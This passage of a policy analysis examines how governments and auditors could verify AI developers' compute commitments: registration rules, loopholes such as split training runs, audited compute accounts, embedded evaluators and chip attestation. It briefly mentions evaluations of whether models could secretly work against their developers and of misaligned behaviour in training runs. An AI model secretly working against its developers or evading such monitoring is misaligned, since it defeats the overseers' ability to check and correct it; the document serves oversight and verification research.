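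Such a rule could have supplied some of the information missing from the public record of Anthropic's delay. If its next pretraining run is above the threshold, Anthropic would have had to list it by 15 October 2026. But the forecast would have covered the period to 15 April 2027, so the notification could have been the same whether the run started in November or January. The bureau would have had a planned start date to measure the delay against only if it had asked for one. The public would not have seen the filings, because they would have been confidential.

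The proposed rule described only a check for completeness. The bureau could have done more, because the rule rested on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from industry. The Act allows officials to inspect a company's records and premises and to take sworn testimony. Its penalties are small, however. Wilfully failing to report carries a fine of up to $10,000 (about a quarter of the price of one H100), a year in prison, or both.

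President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 through Order 14148, according to a note in the U.S. Code, although Ansari attributes the revocation to Order 14179. The proposed rule seems never to have become final. *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI policies, still described it as unfinished in a summary based on a copy from November 2024.

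Ansari thinks the order still showed that governments can run compute-based reporting and that cloud providers can report on their customers. The survey is fair evidence for the first claim. The second has weaker support, because the order only told Commerce to propose regulations requiring American cloud providers to report large training runs by foreign customers. If the order had covered domestic customers too, Commerce could have compared each developer's report with its cloud provider's, as regulators do with the two parties to a credit derivative.

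Trump created a voluntary testing programme in June 2026 through Executive Order 14409, which the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* summarises. The order encourages developers to give the government 30 days' access to a new model before public release, down from 90 in an earlier draft, and expressly rules out licensing or preclearance, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). Because the programme is voluntary, a company can decline to take part, in which case it makes no filing that it could falsify.

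### The European Union

The EU's AI Act contains the clearest duty now in force to notify a government about a large model. Under Article 52, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a general-purpose model passing 10^25 FLOP, or of knowing that it will. The notice must include the information needed to show that the model meets this threshold. The developer may argue that its model is harmless despite its size. The Commission may designate a model that no developer has reported, and it must publish a list of the models in this class.

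The Commission gained its enforcement powers over these models in August 2026. It can demand documents from the developer, test the model itself or appoint experts to do so, and order the developer to restrict or withdraw the model. Fines go up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and also apply to false or incomplete answers. These powers are much stronger than any in the American proposal, but using them is at the Commission's discretion, and Article 52 does not require it to check each notice.

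Testing a finished model also reveals little about how much compute went into it, so the Commission needs the developer's records. The Act doesn't require the cloud provider to file a matching report. The Commission's 2025 guidelines accept estimates that the developer believes to be within 30% of the actual figure, so a company could in good faith report 8 × 10^24 FLOP for a run that took 1.04 × 10^25.

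The same Act creates a database for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses people for credit. It is the closest thing in European law to a register of deployments. Before putting a system on the market, the supplier will have to enter its own name, the system's purpose and the countries where it is on sale. Public authorities will have to register that they use it. Most of the database will be open to the public. These duties don't apply yet. An entry will show that a recruitment tool is available to employers, but not how much compute was used to train its model.

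### China

China requires companies to register services, regardless of the amount of compute involved. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company that offers generative AI to the Chinese public must carry out a security assessment and file with the authorities if its service could influence public opinion or mobilise people. In practice that covers most public chatbots. The company submits the assessment to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration, with details of its training data and its safeguards against banned content. Officials can test the service before they accept the filing.

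A company that builds an app on someone else's filed model goes through a simpler local registration. At the end of 2024, the Cyberspace Administration counted 302 filed services and 105 registered apps, and both lists have grown since. Apps must display the name and filing number of the model they use, so customers can look for proof of registration, much as Hadfield and her co-authors wanted.

This system involves more checking before release than the others described here. It is formally a filing but works like a licence, and officials can order an unfiled service to correct the problem or shut down. But they mainly check for unlawful and politically sensitive output, so a company could pass every test without revealing how large its training run was. The displayed filing number also doesn't prove which model is producing the answers.

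### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations. They must publish a report when they release a new model, and report serious safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months.

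None of this creates a register of training runs. The more useful provision for checking commitments bans developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. Large developers also may not misrepresent whether they are following their own frameworks. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

A company that falsely announced it had paused training because its model had become dangerously good at hacking could well be breaking the law, since the statement concerns how it manages a catastrophic risk. OpenAI's 20% pledge would be harder to bring under the rule because it was a promise about future spending, which a company can make honestly and then fail to keep. The law also excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. To act against the false announcement, the attorney general would first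 need evidence that training had continued, which the company has no duty to file. That evidence may be most likely to come from employees, whom the law protects when they report serious dangers.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It follows California's approach but shortens the deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours, and it requires large developers to register with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The state can use the register to identify which companies to question or sue, but the register does not list their individual training runs. Penalties go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

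Illinois's SB 315 provides for independent audits of large developers from 2028. California's AB 1405, from 2026, provides for a register of auditors that clients and regulators can consult. Both could improve the quality of the evidence, but an auditor who examines only a company's written safety procedures would still have no reason to count its chips.

### Filing, checking and verifying use

The table separates the duty to file from two further steps: comparing the filing with other evidence, and confirming what the chips ran or which model was in service.

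| Rule | Must file | Filing is checked | Use is verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Order 14110 and 2024 proposal (no longer active) | Runs above 10^26 operations; clusters of about 100,000 H100s | For completeness | No |
| EU notification | Models above 10^25 FLOP, within two weeks | If the Commission chooses; it can demand records and test models | No routine check |
| EU high-risk database (not yet in force) | Systems, before sale | National authorities may investigate | No; public bodies declare their own use |
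| China's filing rules | Public services, before launch | Yes, mainly for banned content | Partly; apps display a filing number |
| California SB 53 | Incidents and summaries of internal risk; other reports go to the public | If the attorney general investigates | No |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | The developer's identity; incidents | By a new state office | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | Mainly safety documents | By outside auditors from 2028 | Only if the audit extends to it |
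| California AB 1405 | The auditor's identity | Not a check on developers | No |

Ansari similarly concluded that the EU, Britain and the revoked American order all relied on developers' own compute figures and had no independent technical means of checking them.

A "no" in the last column could also be deliberate. Hadfield and her co-authors wanted a simple register that would build expertise inside government. A register can do that without inspections, and officials could use it to find out which companies to call in an emergency.

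### A training run split across companies

Suppose three American companies train one model in turn, passing the weights from one to the next. Each company uses only 4 × 10^25 FLOP, but the finished model has taken 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP in total.

Order 14110 would probably have covered a model whose training was split among three companies, because it applied to "any model" trained with more than 10^26 operations. Commerce's proposal instead applied to "conducting any AI model training run" above that amount, so each company could have said that it had conducted only a smaller run. A formal joint venture would have had to report, because the proposal defined a company to include "any other organized group of persons". Three firms linked only by contracts would have had a good argument that they did not have to report.

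Under the new wording, even a single company could have split a run. The proposal defined a training run as "any process by which an AI model learns from data", and gave pretraining and later reinforcement learning as examples. A developer that used 8 × 10^25 FLOP for pretraining and 4 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning might have claimed that these were two runs, neither of them reportable. The bureau would presumably have disagreed, but it could have prevented the dispute by keeping the order's wording.

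California's law has a similar gap. A company is a "frontier developer" only if it has itself used, or intends to use, enough compute to pass the threshold. The law includes affiliates' revenue when deciding which developers are large, but has no matching rule for their compute. Each stage of this run would pass the EU's lower threshold by itself, which applies if the model reaches the European market.

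Companies can also avoid registration by splitting their hardware between buildings. The order counted only machines in a single data centre, so an owner could have put half of a cluster in the building next door. Commerce's proposal dropped that condition, but it also raised the minimum network speed from 100 to 300 gigabits per second, which exempted clusters with slower connections. The proposal covered foreign branches of American companies, but a subsidiary incorporated in Singapore and training on chips in Malaysia would apparently not have been covered, since it is neither an American entity nor a branch of one.

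### A model used only internally

The American order and proposal covered models that a company never released, because they applied to training. McKernon and colleagues' registry would not cover such models, because the duty to register begins only with public release. China's rules cover services for the public and exempt purely internal use. The EU's duties generally apply to companies that put a model on the market, so they mostly do not cover models kept in the laboratory. However, a company that plans to release a model has to notify the Commission as soon as it knows that the training will pass 10^25 FLOP.

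California does better because its threshold applies to training, and developers send the state regular summaries of risk from internal use even if the model has no customers. But these summaries need not list the models or say when staff began using each one.

Congress is considering similar duties. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues describe two bills from the summer of 2026. The FRONTIER Act would require developers to publish how they decide to use a model internally, send the Commerce Department periodic confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from such use, and report serious incidents within 72 hours. The AI Incident Reporting Act would also require reports on internal models, including any that had shown, without prompting, that it could substantially speed up AI research. Fist and Khan want Congress to legislate on risk management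 and incidents, but would let companies decide whether to publish how far they have automated their research.

Under both bills, as Fist and Khan describe them, the developer writes the report. These reports would give officials a much better idea of what companies are doing. Officials still could not check Anthropic's promise to keep each new model out of capabilities research for 14 days, because no law described here requires a company to file the date training ended or a log of the internal jobs that used the model.

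### A model extended from one below the threshold

Whether a model crosses a compute threshold also depends on which training counts toward its total. Suppose a developer trains a model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP, just below the American and Californian limits, and later adds another 2 × 10^25, bringing the total to 1.1 × 10^26, above both. Order 14110 would have counted all of it, but the Commerce proposal would have let the company argue that it had conducted two smaller runs. California's law counts the original training and any later fine-tuning or other material changes.

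This works only while one company does all the training. If the first developer publishes the weights and a second company adds the remaining 2 × 10^25 FLOP, neither has used 10^26. The finished model is over California's limit, but neither company appears to be a frontier developer. Leniency is reasonable here, because otherwise a small firm could take on all the duties of a frontier laboratory by fine-tuning a large open model for a few hours. But it also helps a company that arranges for another to finish the training.

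The EU tries to distinguish the two situations by the size of the modification. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies another developer's model normally becomes responsible for it as a new provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original compute. For example, a developer could train a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the EU's limit. A second company could then add 2 × 10^24, which is less than a third of the original, and bring the total to 1.1 × 10^25, above the limit, without becoming a provider. The first developer never passed the limit and the second company isn't normally responsible, so the Commission might receive no notice. It could still designate the model if it learned of the model some other way.

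A register could close this gap if every entry listed the model's parent and the total compute of all its ancestors. But a parent below the threshold has no entry, so lawmakers would have to require a short record for much smaller models, perhaps at a tenth of the threshold, with only the compute and the parent's name. Article 53 of the EU AI Act already has a similar rule, which requires developers of smaller general-purpose models to document their training compute and show the record to the Commission on request. But it exempts most models released under open-source licences, which are the ones that other companies can most easily extend.

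## Audited accounts of how companies use compute

The registration laws passed so far don't require AI companies to report how they divide their compute among customers, research and safety work. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026), posted on 10 November, proposed that companies publish such reports regularly and have outside auditors check them. Lifland belongs to the AI Futures Project, the forecasters behind Plan A. The group's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August, had included requirements on how American companies allocate compute. A week after Lifland's post, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) set out a procedure.

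Lifland argues that nearly every plan for slowing AI down needs audited accounts of compute use, including plans that don't mention compute. For example, Anthropic has promised to keep each new model out of capabilities research for 14 days. Even if an auditor examined every job on the research cluster and found that none used the model, the company could be running it elsewhere. The auditor therefore has to confirm that the company is using its visible compute as it claims and that it has no other compute.

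This shows that an auditor needs a complete inventory of workloads, but not quite that the company must sort all of them by purpose, since an auditor checking a pause in pretraining only has to know which jobs are pretraining. Lifland's second argument for sorting them is that if a company delays training while its researchers keep finding better methods, the improvements accumulate and capabilities jump when training resumes. He calls this a "software overhang" and thinks limiting research compute is a better way to slow progress than only delaying training runs. Anthropic's current delay is open to this objection because smaller-scale research continues. Lifland has "medium" confidence in the whole argument.

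### From the log to the published report

Dean and Larsen's procedure has five steps:

1. The company logs every workload, with its GPU-hours, the type of chip, the time and the person or account responsible. For a research job, the log also includes the code, the datasets and any other jobs it started. For inference, it includes the model, the amount of text processed and whether the output later feeds into training. It includes the transcript too, unless the customer has an agreement that the company will not keep one.
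2. The company converts the hours on different chips into one unit, such as H100-hours.
3. AI classifiers and human reviewers sort the workloads into capabilities research and everything else, and the company estimates how much compute was idle.
4. The company publishes the allocation, perhaps every two weeks, with its method, its conversion ratios, an estimate of the error and any discrepancies that the auditor could not resolve.
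5. An outside auditor verifies the report.

They illustrate the result with an invented company, before and after it moves compute away from capabilities research.

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Serving customers, where the output feeds into training | 2% | 1% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Capabilities research and development | 64% | 19% |
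| Other research and development | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The total for capabilities, which includes customer traffic that feeds into training, falls from 66% to 20%. In the blog version of the proposal, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay by a year an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly build better AI systems. They say they are not very confident in any particular detail and published quickly because they consider the matter urgent. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, would give companies an incentive to reallocate compute and staff only if automated AI research passed a threshold for severe risk.

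### What counts as capabilities research

The third step is the hardest. Dean and Larsen count a workload as capabilities research if it has any positive effect on capabilities, even if it also improves safety. Their main examples are experiments to improve algorithms or data, generating and filtering data, training more capable models, and the internal inference that supports these. They admit that they have no precise definition, but argue that the exact boundary isn't very important as long as a company can't make large gains in capabilities with compute that isn't counted as capabilities research.

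A company under a compute cap has a reason to label every borderline project as safety, so a broad definition of what counts towards the cap makes sense. But much safety research is borderline. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, began partly as safety research and became a standard way to make chatbots useful. Suppose a team wants to train a model to report its own mistakes. This would make the model safer, but probably also a better programmer, so under the broad definition all of the team's compute would count towards the cap. The company might then use that compute for a pure capabilities experiment instead, since it would count no more towards the cap. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* treats this as a general problem for compute accounting, which should be hard to game without discouraging companies from managing their risks responsibly.

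Dean and Larsen want each report to describe about 30 randomly chosen projects that the company did not count as capabilities research, so that outsiders can judge whether the company classified them correctly. Each project's chance of selection would be proportional to its compute. If a company had mislabelled 10% of this compute, the formula for random chip inspections gives a 96% chance (1 − 0.9^30) that the sample would include at least one mislabelled project. Readers would still have to recognise it from the company's own description, so the auditor would need to check the descriptions against the code.

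AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* suggests a less laborious approach, in which inspectors start with the jobs that use the most compute and check whether those are capabilities research. This would find a big training run quickly, but it would be less useful for limiting research as a whole, because a company can learn a lot from many small experiments.

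### Making the hours add up

An auditor can test a company's report with a simple identity:

capacity = declared use + idle + unexplained

Capacity is the number of chips multiplied by the hours in the period.

Suppose a company has 500,000 chips, all H100s. Two weeks is 336 hours, so its capacity for one report is 168 million GPU-hours. If 2% of that is unexplained, the missing hours come to 3.36 million. At 10^15 FLOP per second and 40% utilisation, those hours could have produced:

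3,360,000 × 3,600 × 10^15 × 0.40 ≈ 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP

| Unexplained share | GPU-hours in two weeks | FLOP in two weeks | FLOP in a year (26 reports) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3.36 million | 4.8 × 10^24 | 1.3 × 10^26 |
| 6% | 10.08 million | 1.5 × 10^25 | 3.8 × 10^26 |

A 2% gap is equivalent to 10,000 chips, the size of the example cluster that could pass the EU's threshold in 29 days. Over a year, that many chips could complete a run above California's threshold of 10^26. With a 6% gap, the company could pass the EU's threshold within a single reporting period and California's in a little over three months.

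The 6% row uses Dean and Larsen's estimate that robust auditing could limit the error in these reports to about 6%. They don't think their basic procedure could verify a slowdown, because a company under a cap would have strong incentives to get around it. The estimate assumes additional auditing measures that would work even against a company trying to mislead the auditor. The system is still a proposal, and the 6% figure has not been measured in real audits.

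Whether a 6% error is acceptable depends on the commitment. If the error is six percentage points of total compute, a company that reported cutting its capabilities share from 66% to 20% might really be at 26%, but it would clearly have moved a great deal of compute. A company that reported 15% under a 15% cap might really be at 21%, which is two-fifths more than the cap allows. A report with a 6% error would hardly help verify a promise to train nothing above 10^26 FLOP.

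The auditor also has to measure idle time separately, because if the company logs its workloads and calls everything else idle, the unexplained part will always be zero. In Dean and Larsen's example, 7% of the compute is idle, which would be 35,000 chips in a fleet of 500,000. Some of these would be spares, some would be broken, and some would be in new racks not yet switched on. Power records or maintenance logs could help confirm each explanation. The capacity figure also needs its own evidence, from a chip register or cloud invoices, because hidden chips would not appear anywhere in the identity.

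Converting between chips adds another error. Suppose a company has 100,000 H100s and 100,000 newer chips, and uses all the newer ones for capabilities research. If each newer chip is worth 2.5 H100s, capabilities research takes 71% of the compute. If each is worth 3, the share is 75%. Both ratios could be reasonable for different kinds of work, so the company could change its reported share by about four percentage points without falsifying any logs. Publishing the ratios, as Dean and Larsen propose, would at least let readers see when the company changed them.

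Frequent reports would help an auditor distinguish mistakes from concealment. If measurement errors were random, with a typical size of 2%, they would sometimes make the declared workloads add up to more than the capacity. Over a year of 26 reports, they would mostly cancel out, leaving an average error of about 0.4% (2% divided by the square root of 26). A gap that stayed near 2% all year would need another explanation. The cause could be innocent, such as a type of job that the logging software always misses, but the auditor would know to look for it.

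Dean and Larsen identify two other general weaknesses. A company might use compute outside the system that the auditor examines, or it might misclassify its research. Executives could also lie, or employees could conceal work from them. Dean and Larsen recommend that companies state in each report that they are doing none of these things, and publish the reports where false statements have legal consequences. Companies would start with the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires. The law's maximum penalty is only about the price of 25 H100s, so Dean and Larsen want the reports to move as soon as possible into financial disclosures or another channel with real liability. They expect that chief executives and boards would then check the figures carefully to protect themselves.

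### What Anthropic's accounts show

Anthropic has already published a similar breakdown in dollars. On 26 October 2026 it filed a registration statement with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to sell shares to the public. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of the year, of which $2.38 billion, or 27%, went to serving customers.

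These figures are unaudited. *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* (Strauss and O'Reilly, 2026) explains that the filing contains audited annual accounts but unaudited results for 2026. If an auditor had approved the figures, the opinion would be good evidence that Anthropic had incurred these costs and had divided them among its accounting categories by an acceptable method, but much weaker evidence of what the chips had done.

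One reason is that the accounting categories differ from the ones an outsider would want. The $2.38 billion is the cost of running Claude for paying customers. Tom's Hardware estimates that free use of Claude cost up to another $640 million, which Dean and Larsen would also count as serving customers. Counting it would raise the share for serving customers from 27% to as much as 34%. Anthropic combines training, research and internal use, so outsiders cannot calculate a share for safety research. It also does not disclose how it divides the cost of its shared chips.

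Spending is also a poor guide to GPU-hours. Anthropic uses chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, and hasn't published how much of its compute comes from each. The prices it pays also vary widely. In the third quarter it spent $5 billion on short-term compute, at rates that Strauss and O'Reilly describe as well above those in its long-term contracts. Suppose that long-term compute costs $2 per GPU-hour and short-term compute $4. If serving customers used only short-term compute and everything else used long-term compute, 27% of the cost would buy 15% of the hours. If serving customers used only long-term compute and everything else used short-term compute, it would buy 42%. The true share is probably between the two, but the accounts would be consistent with either.

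The costs also don't show whether the chips were busy. Anthropic records the expense of cloud services as the capacity becomes available, so the expense includes idle chips as well as working ones. Strauss and O'Reilly point out that the company has not disclosed how much of its contracted capacity suppliers have delivered, how much is in use, or how many tokens its models process. They want the SEC to require standard figures for these, just as it requires oil and gas companies to report production in physical units as well as revenue. They are concerned with investors, but reporting in physical units would also help anyone checking a compute commitment.

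Financial accounts are more useful for checking capacity, because a company that secretly rents a cluster still has to pay for it. At $2 per GPU-hour, the 10,000-chip cluster would cost about $43 million for 90 days, or 0.5% of Anthropic's compute costs for half a year. An auditor looking for undeclared clusters could search the company's invoices for this payment. An auditor of the financial statements would have no reason to object to it, because the company could correctly record it as research spending even if the research broke a promise.

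### What an auditor's opinion promises

In an ordinary audit of annual accounts, the auditor gives "reasonable assurance" that the accounts contain no material misstatement, whether through error or fraud. This means high confidence but not certainty, because auditors test samples and rely partly on what managers tell them. A misstatement is material if it could influence the decisions of someone relying on the accounts. In a review, which involves less work, the accountant gives only "limited assurance", meaning that they found nothing to suggest the figures were materially wrong. Auditors who can't get enough evidence usually qualify their opinion or decline to give one.

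An auditor would need an outside standard for compute reports before giving this kind of opinion on one, and the White House Accord also lacks such a standard. No accounting rules define capabilities research, so each company would probably write its own definition.

The auditor would also have to decide how large an error is material. Financial auditors often use a small percentage of profit or revenue, which would be a poor guide here. The company with 500,000 chips has about 4.4 billion GPU-hours in a year. A run of 10^26 FLOP would take 69 million of them, or 1.6%, and a run of 10^25 would take 0.16%. An auditor who treated errors below 2% as immaterial could in good faith approve the report of a company that had broken either ceiling. It would be better to set the limit at the number of GPU-hours that a violation would need.

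Annual audits are also slow. A company's December accounts might be several months old before the auditor signs them, whereas Dean and Larsen would like a report every fortnight. An auditor could perhaps test the logging system thoroughly once a year and check each report more quickly, but the opinion on any one fortnight would be closer to limited assurance.

### Embedded evaluators

An auditor who works inside a company can see a training run stop as it happens, rather than read about it months later. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company followed its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess its models and training methods. Amodei called this access the key step in making any commitment to slow down verifiable, and compared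 the evaluators to the supervisors regulators sometimes station inside banks. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

METR was the first to get this level of access. Six of its staff have Anthropic computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, published on 15 October. They aren't allowed to see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. The restriction on architecture could matter for compute accounting, because evaluators can estimate training compute as roughly six times the number of parameters multiplied by the number of training tokens. A model with 500 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens, for example, takes about 3 × 10^25 FLOP. An evaluator who couldn't see the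 parameter count couldn't check the company's GPU-hours this way.

The arrangement offers a way round the objection that compute figures are too commercially sensitive to publish. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives compute and training information as examples of what the company cannot share publicly for this reason. Its solution is to let evaluators see sensitive material and publish their conclusions. METR could in principle confirm that Anthropic had kept to a compute cap without revealing how many chips the company has, although neither organisation has announced such an assessment.

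Six people may be too few to do this work. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs says that they can review only a slice of what a frontier laboratory produces, whereas large banks have teams of resident examiners and decades of established procedure. The comparison is fair, although his company sells security services. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, thinks evaluators mainly need access to people, since a million documents can be as useless to an auditor as none. He told Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team.

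Chiodo also worries that evaluators who work inside a company will befriend its staff and find it difficult to criticise them. This is a real drawback of embedding, and the whaling inspectors are an extreme example. But evaluators who stay outside would depend on whatever records the company chose to send. Bank regulators can at least rotate their examiners, which would be hard for a small non-profit.

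### Who pays, and who decides what to publish

Anthropic says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. This leaves open who should pay them. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that the field needs a viable business model (*AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, October). Companies pay their own financial auditors, so payment alone needn't disqualify an evaluator. But financial auditors have many clients and a regulator who can punish them for a careless opinion, while AI evaluators have only a handful of possible clients and no such regulator. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some evaluators have also been attacked for their close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has funded much AI safety work,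 so even an evaluator who took no money from AI companies might struggle to convince everyone.

Publication has caused more open conflict. Amodei had promised in September that evaluators could publish their main findings "without editorial control". Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the negotiations, who said that as late as 5 October both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators published. The companies feared that trade secrets would reach competitors. They discussed having employees observe the evaluators, and barring anyone embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time. By 8 October Anthropic had apparently become more flexible with some evaluators. Stan (2026) covered the report in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* on 13 October, two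 days before Anthropic announced its terms with METR.

Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, though it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports and said it only redacted confidential information. Reuters also saw a contract that barred an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the laboratory's consent, a common clause in the technology industry. The clause's effect depends on what the laboratory treats as confidential, which could include nearly every number in a compute audit.

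Anthropic's published terms set three tiers of access for evaluators, and only those in the lowest need its approval to publish. Anthropic cannot veto publication by METR, which is in the highest tier, but it can require narrow redactions. METR can publicly object to these without revealing the redacted material. Readers would then know that a dispute existed, much as they would from a qualified audit opinion.

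Evaluators may also soften their reports even when the company has no formal veto. When METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face attack, they planned to spend two days at OpenAI but needed six, over three visits, and received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit. OpenAI redacted non-public information from their report. The evaluators said that, apart from these redactions, no changes had removed anything important to their conclusions, and they praised the access they eventually got. But they acknowledged that they had worried about deterring companies from inviting evaluators after future incidents, and that this had influenced their decisions about drafting and redaction. Evaluators with a legal right of access would have less reason to worry about this.

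### Staff contact and OpenAI's November contracts

In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their phones. CNBC reported that OpenAI disputed this account, and outsiders can't tell from the public statements which side is right. The dismissals may make other employees more cautious about talking to evaluators, even if OpenAI had good grounds for them.

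OpenAI signed its first contracts for embedded evaluations on 16 November, with METR and three other organisations. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes the terms:

| Evaluator | What it will examine | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One run in the first phase; a broader assessment of monitoring is not yet agreed |
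| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results on models used only internally |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may redact confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but it may not redact information simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect what readers can judge. Apollo may not publish anything based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo may say so.

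This last rule is reasonable because it protects OpenAI from rumours and mistaken recollections. But it would also have made the shortfall in the 20% pledge difficult to report, since the evidence came from employees who spoke anonymously. If a researcher had told an evaluator that the safety team was getting 1% of the compute, the evaluator would have needed OpenAI's confirmation or access to the logs to report it.

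Mowshowitz welcomes the contracts but considers them far short of Altman's promise, because they are temporary, limit whom evaluators can talk to and give no access to the company's internal Slack messages. Balesni had already complained that evaluators had to negotiate for small improvements in access that Altman had publicly promised. Mowshowitz is also disappointed with Anthropic, though less so. In December, he wrote in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that neither company had entirely kept the commitment to employee-like access, partly because they have real intellectual property to protect.

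According to Mowshowitz, none of the four OpenAI assessments covers whether the company keeps its own safety commitments. METR will be able to sample saved copies of the model and monitoring records from the largest reinforcement learning run, but the published terms do not require anyone to count the other runs or add up the GPU-hours.

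## Technical attestation of what chips have run

Even a large team of embedded evaluators could not count every job on a million chips by hand, so some researchers want the chips, or instruments attached to them, to produce the evidence automatically. Chips can already produce a basic form of this evidence. Before sending sensitive data to a rented machine, a customer can request proof that it is running the expected software.

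### How a chip attests to its software

The process has five steps:

1. In the factory, the maker fixes a secret key in the chip, where software cannot read it. The maker also signs a certificate confirming that the matching public key belongs to a genuine chip.
2. When the chip starts, a small program that nobody can change takes a fingerprint of the next program before running it. That program does the same for the one after, and the chip keeps a running record. Engineers call this measured start-up.
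3. The verifier sends the chip a new random number, known as a challenge.
4. The chip signs a report containing the challenge and the start-up record.
5. The verifier checks the signature, follows the chain of certificates from the chip's key up to the maker's own, and compares the record with the fingerprints of approved software.

Software can add to the running record but cannot erase anything from it. At each stage, the chip computes:

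new record = fingerprint(old record + fingerprint of the next program)

If someone loads an unapproved program at any stage, the final record no longer matches the expected one. The challenge shows that the report is recent. Without it, an owner could reuse a report from when the chip was running approved software.

If everything matches, the verifier has good evidence that a genuine chip from this maker started with exactly this software and signed the report after receiving the challenge. But the report does not show what the owner used the software for. The same training program can produce a small permitted model or a large forbidden one, depending on the data, the settings and the number of steps, which the start-up record does not include. Like a chip's signed log, the report covers only one chip.

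The verifier also has to trust the chip's maker, because anyone with the maker's signing key could certify a fake chip. An American customer may accept Nvidia's certificate, but the Chinese government might not. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists untrusted suppliers among the severe security problems of relying on chips. Inspectors could scan a finished chip and compare its layout with the published design, but doing this reliably is still an open research problem. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* cites a 2026 survey that found no single inspection technique sufficient against a highly capable adversary.

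Ansari argues that verification hardware does not have to be tamper-proof, as long as tampering leaves evidence. Nuclear inspectors work to a similar standard. The standard seems reasonable when the owner wants to appear compliant, since a broken seal would start an investigation.

### Workload certificates and receipts

A verifier needs a signed record of a chip's jobs to learn what the chip did after it started. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* calls this record a workload certificate. A certificate might record that the chip ran a program with fingerprint A on data with fingerprint B, and turned weights with fingerprint C into weights with fingerprint D. The company would keep the program, data and weights secret. If a verifier later asked to test them in a secure facility, it could use the fingerprints to check that the company had brought the ones recorded in the certificate.

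Writing an informative certificate is difficult because the chip's system software has to distinguish the model's weights from data in the chip's memory, and the chip's owner may have written the code to mislead that software. The same report lists this as an unsolved problem.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more ambitious device, the "flexHEG". It would put an AI chip, its memory and a "guarantee processor" in one tamper-proof enclosure. Everything entering or leaving the AI chip would pass through the guarantee processor, which could inspect it, encrypt it and sign statements about it. If someone tried to open the enclosure, sensors would trigger a mechanism that erased the signing key and could also permanently disable the chip. The design would be open source so that rival states could examine it.

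The most useful feature for verifying commitments is that many devices could combine their signed statements into one. If each of the 10,000 chips in the example cluster issued an hourly receipt with a serial number, the FLOP it performed, and the fingerprints of the weights it started and finished with, the cluster would produce 21.6 million receipts in 90 days. Software could follow the fingerprints from one receipt to the next, add up the FLOP behind each model, and produce a single signed statement that no model on the cluster had used more than 10^25 FLOP. Outsiders would not learn how many models there were or how large they were.

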